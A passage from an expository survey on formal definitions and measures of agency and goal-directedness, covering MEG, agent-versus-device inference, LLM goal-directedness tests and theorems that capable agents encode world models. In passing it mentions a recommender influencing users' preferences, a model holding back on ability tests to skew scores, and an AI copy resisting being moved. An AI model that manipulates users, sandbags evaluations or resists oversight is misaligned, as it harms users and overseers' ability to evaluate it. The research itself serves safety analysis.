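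However, Shah's construction also applies to this definition. For any machine whose states change deterministically, one can imagine a world whose hidden state is a copy of the machine's state, with a reward of 1 for whatever output the machine gives in that state and 0 for any other. The machine then always has the correct belief and always acts optimally, so even a constantly twitching robot meets the definition. Biehl and Virgo call the combination of a system and its decision problem an agent, so the disagreement becomes one about which decision problems are worth considering. They offer theirs as one possible definition, and it requires exact Bayesian updating and perfectly optimal action, which they don't consider realistic for living organisms.

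The causal test is less vulnerable to this problem because the experimenters change the world and see whether the system adapts, and the twitching robot would just keep twitching. However, the test works only if the system can learn of the changes or the experimenters can rerun the process that created it.

### Whether agency depends on the observer's frame

So far, each verdict has required a choice of variables, a timescale or a decision problem. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. They start from a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and co-authors, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition requires a prior commitment, and call the four commitments together a reference frame.

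They illustrate the boundary between an agent and its surroundings with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or the surroundings depending on the activity. In a program built on a neural network, the agent could be the whole network or only its last few layers, and an earlier result shows that the optimal policy can depend on which we choose.

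For the source of action, they cite Kenton and colleagues, who say in the journal version of their paper that discovering an agent is relative to the variables in the model. For goals, they point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can be described as having that goal. Adaptation raises the same issue as the heating agent did. Whether a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive depends on whether any change of output counts or the rule itself has to change.

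The thermometer example does not fully support the claim about the source of action. Abel and colleagues say that in some cases one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another shows none, but the algorithm found an agent in all three thermometer models, and only the labels differed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* supports the claim better with its earlier complaint that the algorithm finds an agent in the mouse model but none when the mechanism variables are missing.

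Abel and colleagues also call the commitments "arbitrary", but being necessary doesn't make them arbitrary. A car's speed has to be measured relative to something, and a traffic officer has a good reason to choose the road. Similarly, an engineer deciding which part of a system to retrain has a reason to include the training process, while an engineer deciding whether an unplugged copy could resist being moved has a reason to leave that process out. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't formally define a frame or prove their main claim, and that it's unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

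### The boundary dispute after the causal definition

The causal definition does better than Flint's on Daniel Filan's question about the liver. Flint declined to say which part of a person making money is doing the optimising. If we treat the liver's activity and the person's work as separate variables, we can ask what would happen if a different job began to pay more. The person might change jobs, but the liver would go on filtering blood as before. So the work is a decision that serves income, and the liver's activity is not, even though the person couldn't earn without it. If we include evolution, the liver may count as serving survival, but still not income. An engineer can apply the same test to the components of an AI system if it's possible to change what each component's outputs do and let the system adapt.

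This settles the narrower dispute over whether a part that a goal depends on must itself have that goal. The wider dispute over where the agent ends is now about which variables to choose and how much time to allow for adaptation. Flint would probably still disagree with Hubinger and colleagues about the tree. Hubinger and colleagues attribute its apparent purposes to evolution and would not count them as the tree's own, while Flint would point out that the tree can grow a new trunk from a stump within its own lifetime. But they could agree on an experiment, such as changing what a new trunk does for the tree and seeing whether a single tree would grow differently or whether the change would take many generations.

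## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The 2022 algorithm gives a yes or no answer, depending on whether it finds a terminal edge into a system's policy. Other researchers have defined goal-directedness as a quantity. Several of them start from Dennett's intentional stance and measure how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a goal.

### Agent or device

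*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, such as "if the room is cold, switch on". An agent description names a utility function and predicts that the system will usually do whatever maximises it. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to predict as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than the huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers that make up its weights.

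The observer starts with equal confidence in the two descriptions and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over many possible agents, and M_d is its probability averaged over many possible devices. Each agent takes a wrong action with some probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε.

The researchers tested this in a gridworld with four coloured balloons, where each possible goal was to reach one of them. A device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move. The table gives the surprisal of the behaviour under each description (the negative logarithm of its probability), so lower is better.

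| Behaviour | Surprise, device | Surprise, agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the direct route to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes the odds about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow route still counts as an agent's behaviour, because a device would be unlikely to reach that balloon at all.

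The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another run, the system set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The surprise was 64.49 for a device and 92.14 for an agent with one fixed goal, but only 30.30 for an agent that could change its goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the resulting probability subjective.

### Small choices and lucky accidents

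Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that if a system has only a few possible behaviours, each already has a very short description, so describing it by a goal can't shorten it further. The mouse on the ice is an example. It observes nothing before it moves, and one of its two moves is better. Suppose we watch n trials and it goes right in k of them. With the gridworld formulas, the agent average and the device average both give that sequence of moves the probability

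k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at one half, no matter how often it goes to the cheese. The 2022 algorithm avoids this problem by moving the cheese and checking whether the mouse goes to the other side.

The second objection is that the method uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it may classify something as an agent when it is only optimal by accident, like the rock that fits the pipe. The comparison with devices helps somewhat, since "always this size" is a short device description, but it helps less with complicated accidents. The method could classify a long table of perfect moves for noughts and crosses as an agent even if a random number generator had produced it, because the goal of winning is much shorter to state than the table.

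### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which Matt MacDermott and co-authors presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, introduces a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It compares predictions based on a goal with chance instead of with a device.

In the paper's simplest example, cheese appears on the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse sees where it is and moves towards it or away from it. Utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. To predict the mouse's behaviour from this utility, we need to allow for different levels of competence. MEG does this with soft-optimal policies, which choose better actions more often but not always:

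π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

Here, s is what the mouse sees, d is its action, and the sum is over all its possible actions d′. The number β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach optimal.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting value is β = ln 2, which makes the predicted probability 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 under this model and ln 0.5 = −0.69 under a coin flip. The score is the difference, 0.19.

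| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | negative infinite | 0.69 |

In general, for a policy π and a utility function U,

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | parents of D) − ln(1/|D|) ) ].

The sum is over the system's decisions, and |D| is the number of options at each one. For each expected utility the system could attain, the set Π_U contains the most random policy that attains it. Using the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does. In a Markov decision process, where each state depends only on the previous state and action, these policies are exactly the soft-optimal ones.

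The last two rows of the table look odd because a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it. The reasoning is that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests making the score negative when a policy does worse than chance, but uses the unsigned version for simplicity.

A system's score also can't exceed the sum of ln |D| over its decisions, where |D| is the number of options at each decision. A system that makes ten two-way choices can score up to 6.93, while one that makes a single two-way choice can score at most 0.69. MEG therefore measures how much evidence there is of a goal, not how strongly the system wants something. It also means that raw scores from tasks of different sizes are not comparable.

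### Computing the score

For a known utility function, the algorithm searches for the best β. From a starting value, it computes the soft-optimal policy by working backwards from the last step, then compares that policy's expected utility with the system's. It raises β if the system does better and lowers it if the system does worse. The mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time has an expected utility of 0.6. At β = 0 the soft-optimal policy's expected utility is 0, so β rises until it reaches ln 2, where the two expected utilities match.

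Often we don't know what a system might be pursuing. MEG then takes the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as every function of some chosen target variables. A second algorithm adjusts the utility function along with β. When the utility function is a neural network, the search may miss the best solution, so its result is only a lower bound on MEG.

Both algorithms need to run policies in the environment, so recordings of past behaviour are not enough. The researchers tested them in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The reward is 10 on the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. In one experiment they made the task easier by extending the goal over more squares, and in the other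 they made the agent act at random a fraction ε of the time.

| Policy | MEG, given reward | MEG, best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Enlarging the goal area mostly lowers the score for the given reward, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best-fitting utility function stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's route better than the given reward does. So the best-fitting utility function may not be the one the engineers trained the system on.

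In the first row, the search over utility functions produced a lower score than the given reward did. A network able to represent that reward should have scored at least as high, so the search probably missed the highest possible score, as the researchers warn it can.

The drop to 2.4 when only a tenth of the actions are random is also striking. A likely reason is that soft-optimal policies rarely make serious mistakes, while a random action is as likely to be a step towards the cliff as in any other direction. One such step is strong evidence against a high β. MEG therefore depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as the number.

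### Accidents and side effects

MEG avoids the first of Kenton and colleagues' objections, because a single two-way choice can score above zero. It doesn't avoid the second, because its comparison with chance makes an unlikely accident look like strong evidence of a goal. Suppose we give a utility of 1 for blocking the pipe, and the rock is always the right size to block it. If the rock could have been either of two sizes, it scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two sizes. If it could have been any of a hundred sizes and only one fits, it scores ln 100, or about 4.6.

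Adding more varied situations to the model exposes simple accidents. If the pipe is narrow half the time and wide the other half, a rock of fixed size fits only half the time and scores 0. But the table of moves for noughts and crosses gives good moves in every position of the ordinary game, so it scores as high as a program that calculates the same moves. Frozen policies do well for the same reason. A thermostat on a wall, which the 2022 definition doesn't count as an agent, gets the maximum score for keeping a room comfortable.

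*Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that its scores apply only to the situations where they were measured. It suggests calculating MEG after interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, but leaves this to future work. The unsigned version would miss some of the resulting changes in behavior. For example, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would go from always making the better choice to always making the worse one, but only its signed score would change.

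The same weakness affects one of the researchers' proposed uses, detecting whether a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences. The original recommender and its variant both always show the political post, but only the original does so because the post polarises users. A utility function that favours polarised users predicts this behaviour perfectly, so both programs score 0.69 with respect to opinion. Adding users whom no post can polarise wouldn't distinguish the programs either, because a utility function over opinions doesn't predict what those users would be shown.

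### What the utility function may depend on

Shah's construction rewards whatever action a policy prescribes, so every policy perfectly maximises some utility function. MEG uses the utility function that best predicts behaviour, so it could likewise count any policy as goal-directed, depending on which variables the utility function may use.

One version of the twitching robot alternately raises and lowers its arm for ten moves. The table gives its highest MEG score for different classes of utility function.

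| What the utility function may depend on | Highest MEG |
|---|---|
| A lamp the robot can't affect | 0 |
| The arm's position after each move, with fixed values for "up" and "down" | 0 |
| The whole sequence of arm positions | 6.93 |
| The whole sequence of the robot's actions | 6.93 |

In the second row, a robot that prefers "up" should keep its arm up, and one that prefers "down" should keep it down. A robot with no preference should choose at random. None of these preferences predicts alternation better than a coin flip. In the third row, one utility function gives 1 to the exact sequence the robot produces and 0 to every other sequence. It predicts all ten moves with certainty, so the score is 10 ln 2, the maximum. Every other deterministic robot would get the same score with a utility function that rewards only its own sequence.

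MEG therefore distinguishes between behaviours only because the modeller restricts the utility function. The researchers write that any measure of goal-directedness must avoid utility functions that merely "overfit" the policy, and that MEG does so by leaving the system's own actions out of the utility function. For the same reason, they advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs.

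Such restrictions do rule out some preferences. Markov rewards, for example, score each step without reference to earlier history. *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a 2026 paper on the formal languages for stating goals, summarises a theorem that these rewards can represent a preference between policies only if the preference satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth one about time. An unrestricted utility function, by contrast, excludes no behaviour.

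The restriction also has a drawback that Shah had pointed out when he rejected utility functions over snapshots. People care about some things that depend on history, such as whether someone kept a promise. A modeller can add history to the target variables, but the more they add, the closer they come to the case in the third row of the table.

Predictive power alone is not enough to choose the variables, though Abel and colleagues mention it as one possible principle for choosing a frame. According to a theorem about MEG, if some variables block every path between a system's decisions and a target, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. For example, the mouse's final position and the cheese's location together block every path between the mouse's decisions and getting the cheese, so the mouse scores at least as high for that pair as for getting the cheese.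 Its position alone would not block every path, because the cheese's location affects both where the mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese. Choosing the variables with the highest score would therefore move us back along the causal chain towards what the system observes and does, where every deterministic policy gets the maximum score.

An alternative is to penalise complicated utility functions. Orseau and colleagues describe halving a utility function's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, uses sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere, as the sign of a goal. In a simulated taxi task, they trained 50 policies on randomly sampled sparse rewards and 50 on unrestricted random ones, and a classifier learned to tell the two groups apart. Both approaches follow Shah's own remark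 that a utility function someone can write down is likely to be fairly simple, but someone still has to choose the language for writing it.

Formally, then, Shah's construction is correct for unrestricted utility functions but fails for suitable restricted ones. The dispute is now over which restriction to choose, which is close to the question he left open when he said he couldn't draw the line between goals that count and goals that don't. This question is easier to work with now, because two people who disagree about the variables can each calculate a score and see which behaviour their choice would distinguish.

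### Whether the score is objective

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of its counterexamples concern goals that the system can't affect. If a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that has none, its behavior is indistinguishable from random wandering. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way the mouse goes, every choice is equally good.

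MEG is 0 in both cases, since all policies have the same expected utility and the only prediction is a coin flip. This is reasonable if the score measures evidence, but a score of 0 doesn't show whether the mouse wants cheese, because a hungry mouse and an indifferent one both score 0 in an empty maze.

Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. These goals predict the same behaviour until someone offers the mouse something else to eat. CliffWorld has the same ambiguity, since the agent's route fitted a narrower goal better than the goal it was optimal for. More varied tests can rule out some goals, but there will always be others that predict the same behaviour on every test so far.

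*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) accepts that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, responds to the worry about subjectivity by arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. That is a fair defence of MEG as a tool, but it means accepting that a high score shows only that some objective fits the behaviour, not that the system has that objective.

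### Separating effort from ability

A mouse with no sense of smell may want the cheese and still score 0, because it doesn't know which way to go. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, mix up goal-directedness with capability. They define it instead as how far a system uses the abilities it has:

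GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with its abilities − random performance).

One of their tasks asks a language model to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is noisy. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only task. They then simulate the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully during the larger task. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's actual ones 16.5 cm. Its score is then 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. (These numbers are illustrative.)

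Most models tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step of the task. Prompts that encouraged the models helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. Newer models have since replaced both, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

Rohin Shah co-wrote the paper, but his earlier argument doesn't apply to its measure, because the experimenter states the goal in the prompt and doesn't have to search for a utility function. The score measures how hard a model works at an assigned task and doesn't reveal goals that nobody assigned. It also depends on the model doing its best in the ability tests, since a model that held back equally in those tests and on the task itself would look fully goal-directed.

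*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, describes a different kind of scale, which Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical texts about intent. Its lowest level for purpose is purely reactive behaviour. At the second level, a system can restate its goal but is easily redirected, and at the third it keeps its goal within a single context. This scale is easier to apply to a commercial product than MEG is, but it gives no formula for choosing between two goals that fit the same behaviour.

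In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine behavioural tests with an examination of a model's internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

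A useless key distracted the model more. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. An observer who saw only this behaviour could treat these moves as mistakes in pursuing one goal or as signs of a second goal, collecting keys.

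Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that predict information from a model's internal activations. The probes recovered a coarse map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Researchers can therefore judge a move by where the model represented the goal, and avoid mistaking an error in the map for a lack of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard had less success with a cruder test. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but their classifiers could not identify a network's task from its raw weights. The two results are compatible, because many different sets of weights can perform the same task, while Arghal and colleagues looked for particular information in the activations of a single model.

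## What goal-achieving behaviour implies about a system's internal model

Measures such as MEG score a system's behaviour without examining how the system produces it. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal search, so for them these measures leave out the main question. But behaviour may still be evidence about a system's internals, because a system that does well at many different tasks in one environment may have to contain information about how that environment works.

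John Wentworth called for theorems of this kind in a forum post, *Selection Theorems*. He asked what the "type signature" of an agent is, meaning what kinds of things its goals and world model are and how they connect. A selection theorem would show which type signatures evolution, market competition or machine learning tends to select for across a broad range of environments. Wentworth did not expect one theorem to answer every question. One of the post's examples concerns agents with internal state, whose best strategies are Pareto optimal over several utility functions, meaning that no other strategy scores higher on one function without scoring lower on another. This result describes the agents' goals but very little of their world models.

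Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) proves only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. The response could be the same in every state, which would require no model of the system. The theorem therefore doesn't show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, although it has a reputation for proving this.

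### What a robust decision-maker must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a stronger theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They started from Kenton and colleagues' idea that an agent would change its behaviour if it knew its actions had different consequences, and asked what an agent must know to do this well.

In their setting, an agent makes one decision. Its utility depends on the decision and on variables in the environment, some of which the agent may not observe. The decision does not affect those variables. A weather forecaster fits this description, because forecasts don't change the weather.

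Experimenters then change the environment through local interventions. A local intervention fixes a variable's value or changes it by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as swapping left and right. They can also mix interventions by choosing between them at random. They tell the agent which mixture applies, and the agent chooses a policy. The agent's regret, δ, is how much lower its expected utility is than the best policy's.

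Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has zero regret under every such mixture, an observer can, in almost all environments, use the agent's policies to recover the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility. The observer must know the utility function and which variables exist, but doesn't have to observe those variables.

"Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average. The theorem also requires that some change to the environment would alter the best decision. Otherwise the agent could use one policy everywhere without knowing anything about its environment.

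### Finding where the best decision switches

The proof works by finding the exact mixture at which the agent switches its decision. In a version of the mouse example without ice, the mouse always reaches the square it chooses. The cheese is on the right with probability r, which the mouse knows and the observer does not. On each trial, the experimenters leave the cheese where it is with probability q and otherwise put it on the left. They tell the mouse the value of q.

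Going right finds the cheese with probability qr, and going left finds it with probability 1 − qr. When q is small, the mouse should go left. When q is close to 1, it should go right, provided that r is above one half. The two choices are equally good at

q_crit = 1 / (2r).

If r is 0.9, the mouse switches at q = 0.556. An observer who sees it switch there can calculate that r = 1 / (2 × 0.556) = 0.9.

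The same method can reveal causes that the mouse never sees. Suppose the cook tends to put the cheese on the right when the kitchen light is on. The experimenters repeat the test with the light forced on, forced off and left alone. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| Kitchen light | Mouse switches at q = | Inferred chance that the cheese is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Forced on | 0.556 | 0.9 |
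| Forced off | 0.714 | 0.7 |
| Left alone | 0.625 | 0.8 |

Forcing the light on or off changes the switching point, so the light must affect the cheese. When the experimenters leave the light alone, the inferred chance is halfway between the values for forced on and forced off, so the light must be on half the time. The general proof follows the same order, starting with the variables that directly affect the utility and working back through their causes.

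An agent with some regret reveals an approximate model. A mouse with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between q = 0.528 and q = 0.583, so the observer's estimate of r could be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.95. Halving the regret roughly halves this range. If the light changed the chance only from 0.90 to 0.88, the observer could not tell whether the light had any effect. The recovered graph may therefore omit weak causal links, but it contains no false ones.

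Richens and Everitt also tested the method in 1,000 simulated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden variables. They measured how the errors in the recovered graph and probabilities depended on the agent's regret.

They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy after any of these interventions, for any utility function over the same variables. The model and a set of good policies for every intervention therefore contain the same information.

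### Objections to the 2024 theorem

The agent in the theorem receives a description of each intervention. In a forum comment, Richens agreed that this is "unnatural for agents", but replied that adapting to an unknown change using only one's senses is strictly harder. An agent that can do that could ignore the description and still perform well, so the theorem also applies to it. This reply is logically sound, but it means fewer systems will meet the theorem's condition. The mouse in the example senses nothing before it moves, so it could not adapt without a description.

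The theorem shows what an agent already knew only if the agent adapts without practice. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to keep making good decisions she must already know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. A mouse that relearned by trial and error after each change would have the same switching points as one that knew the odds in advance, but its information would come from the new trials. Kenton and colleagues' test is less strict, because it lets the experimenters retrain the system.

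Another objection is to the assumption that a causal model of the environment always exists. Richens and Everitt base this on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that statistical dependence always has a causal explanation. A forum commenter offered the counterexample that two copies of one program, at opposite ends of the universe, would produce the same output although neither affects the other. Richens replied that fixed outputs are not statistically dependent, since each has probability 1 and so does the pair. If the programs read out matching strings of random bits, someone must have copied the string to both, which is a common cause. This answers the objection for frequencies over repeated trials, which are what the theorem uses. But someone who doesn't know what the program will print could still learn one copy's output by seeing the other's, and a causal model of the two machines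 would not represent that kind of dependence.

The theorem also excludes agents whose actions change the environment, such as most robots and the content recommender. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this restriction. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, according to its title, shows the result holds "even under mediation", meaning when the decision affects the utility through the environment.

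The assumption that the observer knows the utility function is harder to drop. Suppose cheese on the left is worth twice as much to the mouse as cheese on the right. With r = 0.9, the mouse now switches at q = 0.741. An observer who assumed that both were worth the same would mistake the mouse's preference for a belief and conclude that r was 0.675.

### From changed environments to new goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem for agents that act over many steps and pursue varying goals in the same environment. The environment has finitely many states, and each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually reach any state from any other. A world model here is an approximation of the transition probabilities.

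The simplest goals are to reach any one of a set of states, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also specify which action to take there. The researchers combine simple goals into sequences and alternatives. For example, a repair robot's goal might be to fix a machine in ten prescribed steps, or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence, so the robot's goal has a depth of 10.

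A goal-conditioned agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns the next action. It has a failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of at most that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. (This δ is a proportion, unlike the regret in the 2024 theorem.) If the true probability of a transition is p, an observer can use the agent's policy to calculate an estimate p̂ that satisfies

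|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For a transition with p = 0.75, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth of goals (n) | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Even an agent with a high failure rate must encode accurate probabilities if that failure rate holds for very long sequences of subgoals. Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at a depth of 101 subgoals can have an error of up to 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent's policy therefore need not reflect that the event can happen at all, which matters if the event is a serious accident.

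### How to extract the transition probabilities

To extract a probability, an observer gives the agent a choice between two bets and watches its first action. Suppose a robot that accepts goals replaces the mouse on the ice. The observer wants to know how often a step to the right from the middle square succeeds, and the true answer is 0.75. The observer gives the robot this goal:

- step right first, and then succeed in at most k of 20 attempts; or
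- step left first, and then succeed in more than k of 20 attempts.

The robot returns to the middle before each attempt, and the whole goal has a depth of 41. The attempts are the same in either case, so the first step shows only which outcome the robot's policy favours. With k = 14, the chance of more than 14 successes is 0.62, so an optimal robot steps left. With k = 15, the chance of at most 15 successes is 0.59, so it steps right. The robot switches at the median number of successes, which is 15. The observer subtracts one half from this median and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 14.5 / 20 = 0.725.

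A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 14, 15 or 16, so the estimate would be between 0.675 and 0.775. More attempts would narrow the range. The observer recovers the whole world model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome. The proof uses only a small set of such goals, so the agent doesn't have to be competent at every goal of the required depth.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. The table gives the mean error in the recovered probabilities.

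| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 5,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none had a failure rate low enough for the theorem to guarantee anything. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the better-trained agents. Increasing the depth beyond 100 barely helped, probably because the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. After 500 steps, an agent has tried each action in each state only about five times.

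However, all of these agents were model-based, meaning that each learned an explicit model of the environment and used it to plan. The extraction procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover an existing model from behaviour alone. It does not test whether agents trained without an explicit model also acquire one.

Pursuing new goals also requires less causal knowledge than coping with a changed environment. Suppose a light and a radio always come on together. An agent planning in an unchanged environment needs only the probability of each combination, and doesn't have to know which one switches on the other. It would need to know this to predict what happens when someone removes the bulb.

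### Short-sighted agents

The bound is useless for goals with a depth of 1, so Richens and colleagues examined these separately. They proved that if an agent is optimal for every goal that its first action must achieve immediately, an observer cannot use its policy to place any limits on a transition probability.

The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects, so every policy is optimal, whatever the probabilities of those effects are. An observer who sees an optimal short-sighted policy can't rule out that the policy is acting in that environment, and so can't rule out any value for a given probability.

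Short-sighted choices still give some information. If the robot steps right to be on the right at the next moment, stepping right must work at least as often as stepping left. The robot needs to know this comparison, but not either probability. By contrast, the bets on 20 attempts depend on how large the probability is.

### What a recoverable model leaves open

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They contrast this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument, in "Intelligence without representation" (1991), that intelligent behaviour can emerge without explicit representations because the world is its own best model. But their theorem leaves open whether a sufficiently general agent could be produced by a training method that engineers call model-free, meaning one that doesn't build an explicit model. If it could, the theorem implies that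 the agent's policy would encode the transition probabilities anyway. Brooks could accept this and still deny that the agent contains an explicit representation of the world.

The theorem applies equally to a program that plans and to a table that lists the right action for every goal and history, so an observer could extract the same model from both. In practice, the table would be impossible to build. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 state-action pairs and so 2¹⁰⁰ sets of pairs that could serve as goals, even before counting sequences of goals. A real system that handled all these goals would need a more compact way to work out its actions. This is a good reason to expect more structure than the theorem guarantees, but it does not show what that structure is.

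Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Since a network's policy depends on its activations, the activations must contain that information too. But the information could be spread across the network in a form no simple probe would find, and the network doesn't have to store it in a separate component.

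A system can have a world model without having a goal. A weather simulator, for example, can predict the effects of seeding a cloud but has no goal of producing rain. In both theorems the goal is given, either as an instruction to the agent or as a utility function that the observer already knows. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Their own procedure infers a world model from a policy and a goal.

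The theorem also has a version for agents with false beliefs. If an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model instead of the true probabilities. But this version assumes that the agent has a world model, so it can't prove that the agent has one.

Shah's twitching robot is a problem for the measures of goal-directedness, but not for these theorems. The theorems require competence at goals or in environments that other people choose, so an observer can't satisfy them by inventing a goal to fit the behaviour. A robot that twitches regardless of the goal it is given will fail at most goals.

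Richens's two theorems narrow the dispute between behaviour and internal structure. Someone who defines agency by behaviour can now show that sufficiently broad competence requires detailed information about the environment, whatever algorithm the system runs. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this work, and its subtitle refers to "selection theorems" for decisions under uncertainty. But neither of Richens's theorems shows whether a system runs the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues require. Richens and colleagues cite 2025 research by Bush and co-authors on planning that emerged in an agent with model-free training. Researchers can examine the computation in such a system directly, and the remaining disagreement is over which computations count as search.

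## Causal definitions of intention and corrigibility

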